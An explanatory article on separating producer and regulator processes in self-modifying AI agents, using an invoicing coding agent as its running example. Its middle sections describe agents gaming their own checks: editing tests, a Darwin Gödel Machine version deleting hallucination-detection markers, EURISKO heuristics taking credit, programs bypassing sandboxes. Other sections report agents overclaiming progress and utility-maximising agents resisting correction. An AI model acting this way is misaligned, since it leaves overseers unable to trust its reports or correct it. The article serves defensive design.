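# Separating producer from regulator in multi-agent AI systems: how the design works and where it fails

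## What is a producer, what is a regulator, and why separate them?

In producer–regulator separation, one process in an AI system (the producer) generates work or proposes changes, and a different process (the regulator) judges them and decides which take effect. Engineers mainly use it for agents that can change their own instructions, tools or code, because little stops an agent that approves its own changes from keeping a bad one. The regulator is software, often a second agent or a set of tests, not a government body that regulates AI companies.

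A language-model agent combines a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) with software that lets it act. The model only produces text, so when it writes a request to open a file or run a command, other software has to carry out the request and return the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this software the harness and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Anthropic uses "scaffold" as another word for harness, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and formats that the model works from, and "orchestrator" for a controller that manages several agents, each with its own harness. For self-modifying systems, the useful sense of "harness" is the broad one, which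 covers all the ordinary software around the model, including whatever stores its state and starts other agents.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long tasks fill the window, so harnesses either summarise the older material or clear it and start a fresh run from written notes. Anything an agent needs beyond a single run must therefore be saved in files. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a typical set: a plan, a progress log, and a file named AGENTS.md that serves as a "rolling rulebook". The agent starts each run with no memory of the last and reads enough from these files to carry on.

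An agent that can write to its own rulebook can change its later behaviour. This is a form of self-modification, which also includes changes to an agent's memory, tools, code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) counts memory entries, new tools and rewritten prompts as lasting updates, even without retraining, because they alter how the agent acts on later tasks.

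### A coding agent that edits its own instruction file

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's invoicing program. Before each task, the harness loads a file of standing instructions on which commands run the tests, which folders to leave alone, and how to format dates. After a failed task, the agent may rewrite that file.

Suppose a task fails because a slow test of the payment code ran out of time. In the simplest arrangement, a single process handles the response. The agent that failed reviews its own conversation, blames an unreliable test, writes a new instruction ("skip payment tests that take longer than a minute"), decides that the instruction is a sensible lesson and saves it. The agent in the next run starts with that instruction. It has no record of where the instruction came from and no reason to treat it differently from one that a human engineer wrote. Tasks now finish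 on time, which looks like progress, but the skipped tests can't catch a later edit that breaks the payment code.

With two processes, the agent that worked on the task becomes the producer, and it may write its new line only to a separate proposal file. The harness then starts a regulator in a new run with an empty context window and gives it the current instructions, the proposed ones and the record of the failed test. The regulator tries the proposed instructions on some earlier tasks, including one in which the payment code really was broken. It finds that an agent using the new line misses the fault, so the harness discards the proposal and keeps the old file. If the proposal had passed, the harness would have copied it into place, because the producer has no permission to do so. The gate is the step at which a proposal passes, fails or later gets rolled back.

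*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system close to this example. The agent retrieves a notice about a flagged failure, inspects the record of what happened, diagnoses the failure and writes a candidate rule for its own behaviour. It cannot make the rule permanent just by declaring it good. The rule must first pass a test against evidence, which replays earlier cases where suitable ones exist.

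There are practical reasons for taking that power away. In an engineering post on agents that build whole applications, Anthropic reports that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer would find it mediocre. This is most visible in design, where no test can settle the question. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised a piece of work while a simulation of users, which the agent could not access, measured the real effect of each revision. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured result stayed level or fell in 56 per cent of them. Because the agent always claimed an improvement, its claims could not be used to tell good revisions from bad ones, and a gate that relied on them would let every revision through. The study is a pilot in draft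 form, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the general pattern.

### Other names and older forms

"Producer" and "regulator" are not standard terms. The same design is also called generator and evaluator (Anthropic's terms), builder and verifier, proposer and gate, or maker and checker, and researchers who train models usually say policy and verifier. An "evaluator" or "judge" may only assess the producer's work, a "gate" can block it, and a "regulator", as the word is used for self-modifying agents, does both.

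The idea is much older than language models. Accountants and security officers call it separation of duties, which means that no single person can complete a sensitive transaction. In a bank, for example, one employee enters a payment and another must approve it before any money moves. The rule guards against honest error as well as fraud, but it requires extra labour. Builders of spacecraft and other critical systems use independent verification and validation, in which a team outside the development organisation checks the software. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 covers that team's technical, managerial and financial independence, because a project manager who controls the checkers' budget can easily overrule them.

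Marvin Minsky applied the idea to the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He imagined an "A-brain" connected to the senses and muscles, and a "B-brain" connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain could notice that the A-brain was repeating itself and interrupt it, without understanding the problem the A-brain was working on.

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, pair a network that makes images with one that learns to tell them from real photographs, and train each against the other. Anthropic says they inspired its generator and evaluator. Unlike a regulator, the second network supplies a training signal but cannot block a change to the system. The two networks are also designed to learn together, while a regulator that learns alongside its producer may lose the independence that made it useful.

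### Process, information and authority

These older forms separate different things. A bank divides the power to act, the spacecraft builder divides organisations, and Minsky's B-brain differs from the A-brain mainly in what it can observe. A designer of an agent system can likewise separate the process, the information or the authority, and can separate one without the others.

Separating the process means that the regulator is a different run, with its own context window and instructions. This is the easiest step, since the harness only has to start another agent, but it achieves less than one might expect. Anthropic found that a separate evaluator still tended to be lenient towards language model output. In early runs it identified real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The split did let the developer adjust the evaluator separately. Over several rounds,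 the developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that a human would have disputed, and rewrote its instructions. This proved far easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

A new run may still use the same model. Model independence goes further by running the regulator on a different model from the producer, because two copies of one model are apt to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to justify the design of a system that controls robots through code. It argues that a critic produced by the same model would confirm its own errors, but does not measure the effect. Its preferred comparison is the software test, a verifier that does not depend on the model at all.

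The producer and regulator can be separated by what information each one sees. A regulator has context independence if it does not see the producer's conversation, its reasoning or the tests it wrote for itself. Withholding these removes a source of persuasion, but the regulator then needs other evidence. Anthropic's guide distinguishes a transcript, which is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from an outcome, which is the state in which the agent left the world. For example, a transcript may end with a statement that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

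Park and Choi tested how much this line matters by varying only the evaluator's source of information, with the agent and its tools held fixed. Their strongest "in-band" judge, one confined to what the agent had produced, read the full text of the work, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Of the cycles it accepted, 44 per cent were regressions as measured by the simulated users, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements. On a comparison task whose success anyone could verify from the work itself, the same judge accepted no false progress. The judge was equally skilled on both tasks, but only on the second did the work contain the evidence it needed. The invoicing agent's regulator faces the same problem as the judge on the first task. The effect of a new instruction does not show in its wording, so a regulator that reads only the proposed line is judging how plausible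 it sounds.

Separation also depends on what the producer learns about the regulator. Jiang observes that once a loop returns a reference measurement to the agent, the agent's updates can begin to exploit it. Withholding the measurement may reduce output only slightly. In a small pilot, Park and Choi hid the simulated users' scores and returned only the verdict, and average real-world output was 110.0, compared with 113.0 with full feedback.

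Authority is the power to apply a change or to block one. A review agent that can only leave comments has no authority, because the producer can ignore them. Anthropic gave its evaluator the power to block. Every criterion had a hard threshold, and a single score below it failed that stage of the work. However, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against giving a language model final authority. It accepts that an evaluator which is occasionally wrong can be a useful component, but argues that if the evaluator has final authority over an optimiser that runs for thousands of iterations, the optimiser will find and exploit its errors. The paper would make the model an adviser, along with any other model that engineers add to correct it. On this view, a regulator works best when the models' fallible judgements feed into fixed rules, which hold the power to accept a change.

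### Separation in name only

Giving two agents different roles does not separate them if they share files and have equal permissions. Suppose the invoicing company runs a producer and a regulator under the same user account, in the same folder. The regulator has its own prompt, its own run and perhaps a different model. The producer can still change the instruction file directly, edit the tests that the regulator is about to run, or rewrite the regulator's prompt. It could do this without intending to deceive, because its job is to make a failing task pass and editing the test is one way to do that. A simple check is to switch the regulator off and see whether a proposed change can still take effect. If it can, the regulator was only advising, because changes did not require its approval.

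Anthropic's agents communicated through shared files, with one agent writing a file and the other reading it and replying. This is a convenient way to pass work between runs that have no common memory, but it is dangerous if the producer can edit whatever decides the verdict. Before each stage, the two agents also agreed on a written contract. The generator drafted the plan for that stage and the tests of its success, and the evaluator sent the draft back until both accepted it. This turns a vague brief into testable terms, but it also gives the producer a say in the standards it is judged by, and the evaluator's review is then the only protection against tests that are too easy.

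Park and Choi enforced their boundary by placing the simulated users behind container and network isolation, so the agent's software environment had no route to them. They verified the boundary at the start of every run and scanned for leaks in every cycle. Most working systems use weaker separation, and commonly rely on a protected core, a part of the system that none of its agents can change.

### How far the verifier depends on the agent

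Separation is also a matter of degree, and Jiang's survey offers a way to order designs. It covers agents that work with images, screens and robots, and describes each cycle of self-improvement as an update

A(k+1) = f(A(k), H(k), D(k), V(D(k))),

where A(k) is the agent at cycle k, H(k) the history so far, D(k) the agent's latest attempts at its tasks, V the function that scores them and f the operation that writes the change. V does the regulator's judging. Jiang calls it agent-independent if its preferences among attempts at the same task rest only on those attempts and on material fixed before the loop began, excluding copies of the agent's own model. If the preferences depend on the current agent, V "reads" that agent.

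The most dependent verifiers change whenever the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) changes. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a family that scores behaviour using only quantities the robot's own policy or world model already computes. Other verifiers treat the majority vote among an agent's own answers as correct. Jiang reports that verifiers of this kind drift or inherit the agent's errors. The labels that vision-language systems generated for themselves got worse over successive rounds, but their questions also got harder, which makes the rounds hard to compare. Answers computed by a program were correct for 94.4 per cent of the questions that one such system retained.

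Verifiers that lag behind the policy, such as a moving average of its past versions, depend on it less, and frozen verifiers, such as the model as it stood before the loop started, depend on it less still. Jiang also places co-trained verifiers in this less dependent group, even though the survey also notes that the accuracy of co-trained reward models drifts with the policy they score. Freezing a verifier stops the drift but keeps any bias it had at the start, and a frozen copy of the agent probably shares some of the agent's preferences. Tests, answer keys and judges from outside the agent's lineage depend on the agent least.

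The survey also gives a measure of what dependence puts at risk. A verifier's fidelity, F, is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task that it ranks in the right order, leaving ties aside. At F = 1/2 its scores are no better than chance, and below that they steer the agent away from the goal. If a verifier judges single attempts correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent and equally likely for successes and failures, then

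F = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²).

An accuracy of 80 per cent gives a fidelity of about 94 per cent, but this calculation holds only if the errors on a task are uncorrelated. They will probably be correlated when the verifier is close to the agent it scores.

The invoicing agent's model never changes, but a regulator running on the same model can still change through its instructions. If the harness loads the shared instruction file into the regulator's context window too, every accepted proposal changes both the producer and the regulator. An accepted line about skipping slow payment tests would then apply to the regulator's next inspection. Giving the regulator its own instructions, which the producer cannot edit, prevents this. Jiang found no report that compares further degrees of independence, so how much reliability each one adds is unknown.

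## How do self-modifying agents damage themselves?

A self-modifying agent can damage itself in four main ways. It can corrupt the score that measures its work, delete an ability or rule it needs, pick up bad habits from its own experience, or train on its own output until quality falls. Most documented cases come from small research systems. Several of those systems had an external test, but the damage affected something the test did not cover.

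### Corrupting the score

Suppose the harness scores the invoicing agent by running a set of tests, and the agent has permission to edit those tests. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent in this position would make the edit. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its own goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. The paper states his argument mathematically and finds that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates the value of a change.

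In their model, a utility function u gives each possible history of events a number between 0 and 1. At step t, the agent picks an ordinary action and also picks u(t+1), the utility function that its next version will use. If it picks its current function, u(t), again, it has not modified itself. The agent aims for the highest total utility over time, and a discount factor γ makes each later step count for less. Let h be the history after the current step, π the agent's present policy and π′ the policy it will have after the change. The value Q of a step then has three possible definitions:

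Hedonistic: Q = E[u(t+1)(h) + γV(h, π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u(t)(h) + γV(h, π)]

Realistic: Q = E[u(t)(h) + γV(h, π′)]

E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule. For the ignorant and realistic agents, u(t) stays fixed throughout that calculation. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent uses its current utility function and accounts for how its modified version will behave.

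Suppose honest work scores 70 on the original tests. If the invoicing agent edits the tests, its later work will score 100 on the edited tests but only 40 on the original ones.

| Agent | Value it gives to editing | Value it gives to honest work | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 70 | Edits the tests |
| Ignorant | 70 | 70 | May do either |
| Realistic | 40 | 70 | Leaves the tests alone |

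The ignorant agent expects to keep working honestly after editing the tests, so it predicts a score of 70 whether or not it edits them and has no reason to avoid the edit. If it does edit them, its true score drops to 40.

A hedonistic agent can install a function that gives every history the maximum utility of 1. Its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which no strategy that keeps the original utility function can beat. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and sends a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody reverses the change. They suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about its own survival.

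If the realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will provably do equally well by that function, at least in the situations it reaches. It would not switch to a worse policy, because it would judge the switch by the same function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, whereas a language model has to guess. The realistic agent also protects a badly chosen utility function as firmly as a good one and will resist designers who try to correct it. If its designers meant it to learn better values over time, it may modify itself to stop learning.

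Language-model agents don't calculate utilities in this way, but the three rules also describe how a harness can handle self-modification. A harness that scores each new version with that version's own tests acts like the hedonistic agent and prefers the edited version, 100 to 70. A harness that saves changes without testing their effect acts like the ignorant agent. If a separate regulator runs the present tests on the modified agent, it scores the edit at 40, as the realistic agent does, and rejects it. Engineers can still change the tests later, so this design avoids the realistic agent's resistance to correction.

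The proof does not cover tampering with evidence. A realistic chess agent would not change its utility function, but it might still alter the program that reports who won. Two real systems found similar ways to tamper with evidence.

EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, invented new concepts and rules. Its predecessor, AM, explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes AM's limits to its inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. EURISKO could therefore also create and change heuristics, and it gave each one a numerical worth that rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest worth in the system by finding valuable discoveries that other heuristics had made and adding its own name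 to the credits.

An ordinary check would not have solved this, because the heuristics could change any code in the program, including the check. EURISKO's developers made a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify, an early example of a protected core.

The same weakness appeared some forty years later in a coding agent that rewrites its own code, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on coding tasks instead. It starts from one simple agent, which can run commands and overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version from an archive, favouring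 those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The underlying language model stays the same.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents became able to replace a single passage of a file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are dated. Much of the improvement was probably genuine, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's result, without having been developed on it.

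In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a different target, which was to stop inventing tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text, such as a report that six tests had passed, without running anything. To catch this, the harness wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. A version that never did this and used real tools throughout could score up to 2.0.

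One version scored 1.67 with a legitimate but partial fix, which grew out of better records of tool use and removed invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The check then found nothing, although the underlying fault remained.

The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible. But hiding them was not enough, because the agent could still edit the code that produced the evidence. A gate that compared only the scores would have selected the cheating version over the honest one. The invoicing agent's record of test runs therefore needs the same protection as the tests, and the harness should write that record from outside the agent's folder.

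The Darwin Gödel Machine did have a protected core of sorts, since its agents could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this restriction to the cost of computing, not safety, and suggest letting agents improve that part as well. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, already let agents edit the modification procedure itself. This may speed up improvement, but it also lets agents change more of the machinery that a regulator would need to rely on.

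### Deleting abilities and rules

EURISKO also came close to erasing its own work. It produced a heuristic for deleting every machine-made rule, because rules written by humans tended to be better than its own. The heuristic was itself machine-made, and by luck EURISKO deleted it first. The observation behind the heuristic was reasonable, but deleting all those rules at once was dangerous without a trial or a way to restore them.

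Besides luck, EURISKO had Lenat to protect it. The journalist George Johnson reports that Lenat left the program running each night and returned in the morning to encourage its most promising ideas and weed out mistakes. When EURISKO's designs won a war game tournament, Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program about 40 per cent. He thought that some of the errors he noticed would have wasted an enormous amount of time before EURISKO corrected them. In effect he was its regulator, so the program's successes are weak evidence of how it would have done without one.

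An agent that deletes the wrong ability may be unable to repair itself. If a coding agent breaks its own file editor, it can neither do its work nor undo the change. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first tested each new version on ten tasks and kept only those that still ran and could still edit code. They also compared the full system with one that had no archive and always built on its latest working version. Without the archive, a poor modification made later improvements harder to achieve, and the system ended with lower scores on both benchmarks.

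The archive also shows that strict gates can block later improvements. At rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a new version scored lower than its parent, yet the same line of descent later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A gate that rejected every drop in score would have ended that line. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers, addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are as a group. Neither approach requires anyone to use the weaker versions for real work. The invoicing company could likewise keep a rejected instruction file for further experiments while its agent keeps running on the old one.

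Safety settings are also easy to lose. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) reported that about 0.42 per cent of 10,000 self-improvement programs written by GPT-4 appeared to bypass the sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted code). Adding a warning did not reduce the rate.

An agent may delete a rule while tidying its instruction file. Suppose the invoicing agent rewrites this file after every task, and any given line has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite. The line's chance of surviving twenty rewrites is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the line covers foreign-currency refunds, which come up once a month, many tasks may succeed before anyone notices that it is gone. Other edits replace a rule with one that fixes one case but breaks another that used to work.

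### Drifting through experience

An agent can damage itself through a series of changes, none of which looks harmful on its own. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied existing self-improvement methods to ordinary tasks and measured whether the resulting agents had become less safe. They call the harmful kind of change "misevolution". It can happen without an attacker, even while the agent gets better at its main task.

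Several of their experiments used RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code that a safe agent should refuse.

| What changed | System | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, on Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero, 14-billion-parameter coding model | 32.5% | 5.0% |

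In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. With those summaries in its context window, it refused far fewer malicious requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, although the model's weights had not changed. The experiment compared an agent with no memory to one with a full memory, so some of the effect may come from filling the context with text about coding, regardless of the lessons in it. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied too uncritically on its past experience. When they told it to treat the memories only as reference material, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent.

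An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal from its memory. Researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, even though it now harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. None of the models behaved unsafely without the memory. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the result shows how easily the models can be misled, but not how often this happens in real use.

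A longer simulation of customer service suggests how such a habit might start. The agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first, then became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This is a single simulated scenario with few test queries, but it shows that drift can be abrupt enough to give no warning to a regulator that looks for a gradual decline.

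The tool experiments tested what happens when an agent writes a tool for one task and reuses it for another. An agent might write a tool to unpack an archive file and later use it on a file that someone has built to overwrite system files. Across 25 such pairs of tasks and eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases, ranging from 56 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 per cent with GPT-4o. The 76 per cent figure in the paper's introduction applies only to the worst model. Another language model judged the results, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy.

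Averaged over the eight models, the tool was faulty in 34.5 per cent of cases, and in a further 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. A gate that caught every faulty tool at creation would therefore have missed nearly half of the failures. Shao and colleagues proposed a second check when the agent reuses a tool in a new setting, but did not test it.

Agents also adopt tools that other people have written. The researchers made 371 malicious samples by hiding code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked models to package the projects as tools. The best model refused only 7.28 per cent of them, partly because the instructions told models to rely mainly on each project's description and use the code only for reference. When the researchers explicitly asked for a safety assessment, the same model refused 69.0 per cent but still let nearly a third through.

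In one experiment, an optimiser called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent to improve its results on programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and then selected one. The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, and for a malicious request the most detailed answer is often the most dangerous. In one case it chose code that communicated with an attacker's server rather than code that only simulated this by printing messages. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The steps looked harmless, so a human or model that inspected the workflow would probably have approved it, and only a test with malicious requests would have revealed the problem.

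Changes to the model itself produced a slower decline. In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by solving them, while ordinary software runs the code to verify the answers. Shao and colleagues tested two models at every tenth step of a 200-step training run and found that their safety declined gradually, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They also compared four models before and after training on HarmBench, a broader set of 400 harmful requests, and found that the share of safe responses fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. Subsequent safety training raised one model's share from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original 64.0.

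Another agent in the study operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. Its overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent, but the agent became safer in the CAPTCHA category. The study used models from 2025 and earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

### Training on one's own output

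Absolute-Zero learned from problems it had written itself, but running the code provided a check on its answers. Without such a check, a model that trains on its own output can also lose the knowledge it started with. Shumailov and colleagues called this "model collapse" in *Nature* in 2024. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises their finding as follows: the rare parts of the original data disappear, and the model drifts towards a degenerate approximation of its original knowledge. Alemohammad and colleagues had reported in 2023 that quality or diversity declines from one generation to the next unless each receives enough fresh, real data. They called this Model Autophagy Disorder ("autophagy" means self-eating).

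Random sampling alone can cause the loss of rare cases. Suppose that one invoice in 100 uses an unusual date format, and that a model has learned this proportion perfectly. It writes 100 invoices to train a second model, which writes 100 more to train a third. The chance that the first batch contains no invoices in the unusual format is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If there are none, the second model learns that the format never occurs, and no later model can bring it back. By the second batch, the chance that the format has disappeared is about 53 per cent.

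The unusual format can disappear even though each model copies its training data exactly and most of the invoices it writes are good. If the company repeated the experiment many times, the format's average frequency would stay at one in 100, because it becomes more common in some runs as it vanishes from others. An average can therefore hide the loss, so *SIGMA* (2026) calls for measuring diversity as well as average quality.

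Systematic errors make the decline faster. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) shows that biased estimates get worse when each generation learns from the last. Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a bell curve, gives on average only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, where n is the number of samples. With ten samples per generation, the expected variance falls by a tenth each generation. After ten generations it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original.

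Later research has qualified the warning. The invoice example makes the severe assumption that each model sees only the output of the one before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that a loop can avoid collapse if new synthetic data is added to the existing data instead of replacing it. If the company keeps its original invoices in the training set, the unusual date format will stay there too, though perhaps as a smaller share of the total. SIGMA describes less encouraging theoretical work, in which degradation persists even when a constant fraction of the training data is real. The two findings are compatible, because a model may avoid runaway decline and still be worse than one trained only on real data.

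How much of this applies to agents is less clear. SIGMA notes that most studies follow a single model, or a fixed chain in which one model teaches the next, while real synthetic data comes from many models and from retrieved documents. Agents that train on their own transcripts also often discard failed attempts first, which supplies some correction from outside the model. But this filter keeps any mistakes the verifier misses, and it does not restore rare cases the agent has stopped attempting.

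## How is the separation built?

A separated design divides each self-modification into steps and gives no single process the power to carry out all of them.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the invoicing agent has again run out of time on a slow payment test. A full cycle, from the failure to a possible rollback, could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who acts | What it can see | What it cannot write to |
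|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Monitoring code in the harness | Test results and the log of the agent's actions | The agent's instructions |
| Propose a change | Producer | The failure report, the log and its current instructions | Anything except the proposal file |
| Run it in isolation | A trial copy of the agent | The trial tasks, without the expected answers | Anything outside its sandbox |
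| Test it | Regulator | Both sets of instructions and the results under each | The proposal, the tests and the live instructions |
| Accept or reject | Fixed code in the harness | The regulator's scores and the thresholds | The tests and the scores |
| Record the reason | Harness | The whole cycle | Earlier entries in the record |
| Roll back if needed | Harness or a human engineer | Later failures and the record | Earlier entries in the record |

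Monitoring code starts the cycle because an agent that decides what counts as a failure can overlook its worst ones. The producer does not see the protected cases (the past successes that the regulator re-runs), since it could otherwise write an instruction that handles those cases and little else. The regulator is not allowed to correct the proposal, even when the correction is obvious, because it would then be producing wording that nobody else has checked.

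The trial matters because a plausible fix can rest on a wrong diagnosis. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), from a group at JPMorgan Chase, describes a coding system called SEA in which about half of one search's edits failed to apply. Most of the failed edits targeted code that an earlier edit had already replaced. At first, though, the model seemed to be copying the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines along with the text. SEA tried stripping the signs on 34 recorded failures, and this repaired none of them.

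SEA also writes a record called a certificate for every round, with the decision, the measurements behind it and the share of a fixed error allowance that the test used. For the invoicing agent, the record should include both versions of the instruction file, the replayed cases, their scores, and the versions of the model and tests. An engineer can then repeat the decision, and may need to when the company changes models.

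Restoring an old instruction file is easy, but it may not undo the damage a faulty instruction has caused. For example, the harness cannot recall an invoice that the agent has already sent. The regulator also tested later instructions with the faulty one in place, so they need another test once the harness removes it.

### Keeping the agent away from its controls

These restrictions work only if the agent has no route to the files it must not change. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, explains how the company built such a barrier in a hosted service for long-running agents. The first version put the harness, the session log, the code that Claude wrote and the access tokens for outside services in a single container, a packaged environment with its own files and programs. If the container failed, the session was lost. An attacker who hid instructions in text that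 Claude read also only had to get Claude to look for the tokens in its own environment.

Anthropic then decoupled "the brain from the hands". The brain is Claude and its harness, and the hands are the sandboxes and tools that carry out actions. The session log, which the system can only add to, became a separate part. The harness now runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text back. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude and can start another from a standard recipe. If the harness fails, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

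Code in the sandbox can no longer reach the tokens. The service uses the code repository's token when it sets up the sandbox, to copy the files and configure the connection. It keeps tokens for other services in a vault, and a proxy fetches them to make calls on Claude's behalf. Anthropic could have issued tokens with narrower permissions instead, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with them, which may fail as models improve.

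The change also made the service faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may never use. The median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60 per cent, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90 per cent.

This design isolates the agent but does not control which changes are kept. Claude never handles the token, but it can still send code to the repository from inside the sandbox. The invoicing agent could change its own instructions and tests in the same way if they were in that repository. The company would have to store them elsewhere or block direct changes to those files.

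### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, by Sina Tayebati and colleagues, describes a system that adds a gate to an existing agent. The system's four stages are Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent changes its behaviour by writing rules. It can read and write in a workspace outside its context window, but it cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules.

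In the Detect stage, an evaluation service scores each turn of the agent's work from 0 to 1. A low score halfway through a long task may only mean that the agent has not finished, so the harness tracks how the scores change. It reports a stall if the score goes ten turns without beating its previous best by at least 0.02 and that best is below 0.5. It reports a regression if the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. Only a stall or regression triggers more intensive checks of whether the agent called the right tools with the right inputs. If these checks or a direct test of the outcome confirms a fault, the harness saves the session as a case for later replay. Otherwise it only notifies the agent of the trend.

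The evaluator can cause false alarms. During development on one benchmark, the language models judging the agent penalised it for using the harness's own diagnostic tools. They blamed these tools in 14 per cent of sampled explanations and gave 31 unjustified scores of zero. After the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions, that rate fell to 0.17 per cent, with one unjustified zero.

The Notice stage puts a report in the workspace. The agent's standing context contains only an index of rule files and pending notices, so the agent has to open a file to read its rules. In the Heal stage, the agent inspects the failed turn and writes a candidate rule. The harness pauses after every turn until the evaluation is complete, so a new rule can affect the next turn.

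Validate is the gate. The harness replays at most three failed cases that match the rule's target and at most two protected cases, with the candidate rule in force, and compares the new scores with the originals. It accepts the rule if both of these conditions hold:

- The target metric rises by at least 0.05 on at least one failed case.
- No metric falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case.

The second condition takes precedence, so no gain on the target can compensate for damage elsewhere. This condition also applies within the failed cases. A session that failed because the agent used the wrong tool may still have scored well for coherence, and the new rule must preserve that score.

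Two rules that the invoicing agent might write illustrate how this works. Under Rule A, the agent runs slow payment tests in the background and waits up to ten minutes for the results. Under Rule B, the earlier shortcut, it skips payment tests that take longer than a minute. The scores are invented, and those not shown stay the same.

| Replayed case | Metric | Original | With rule A | With rule B |
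|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed: payment test timed out | Task completion | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
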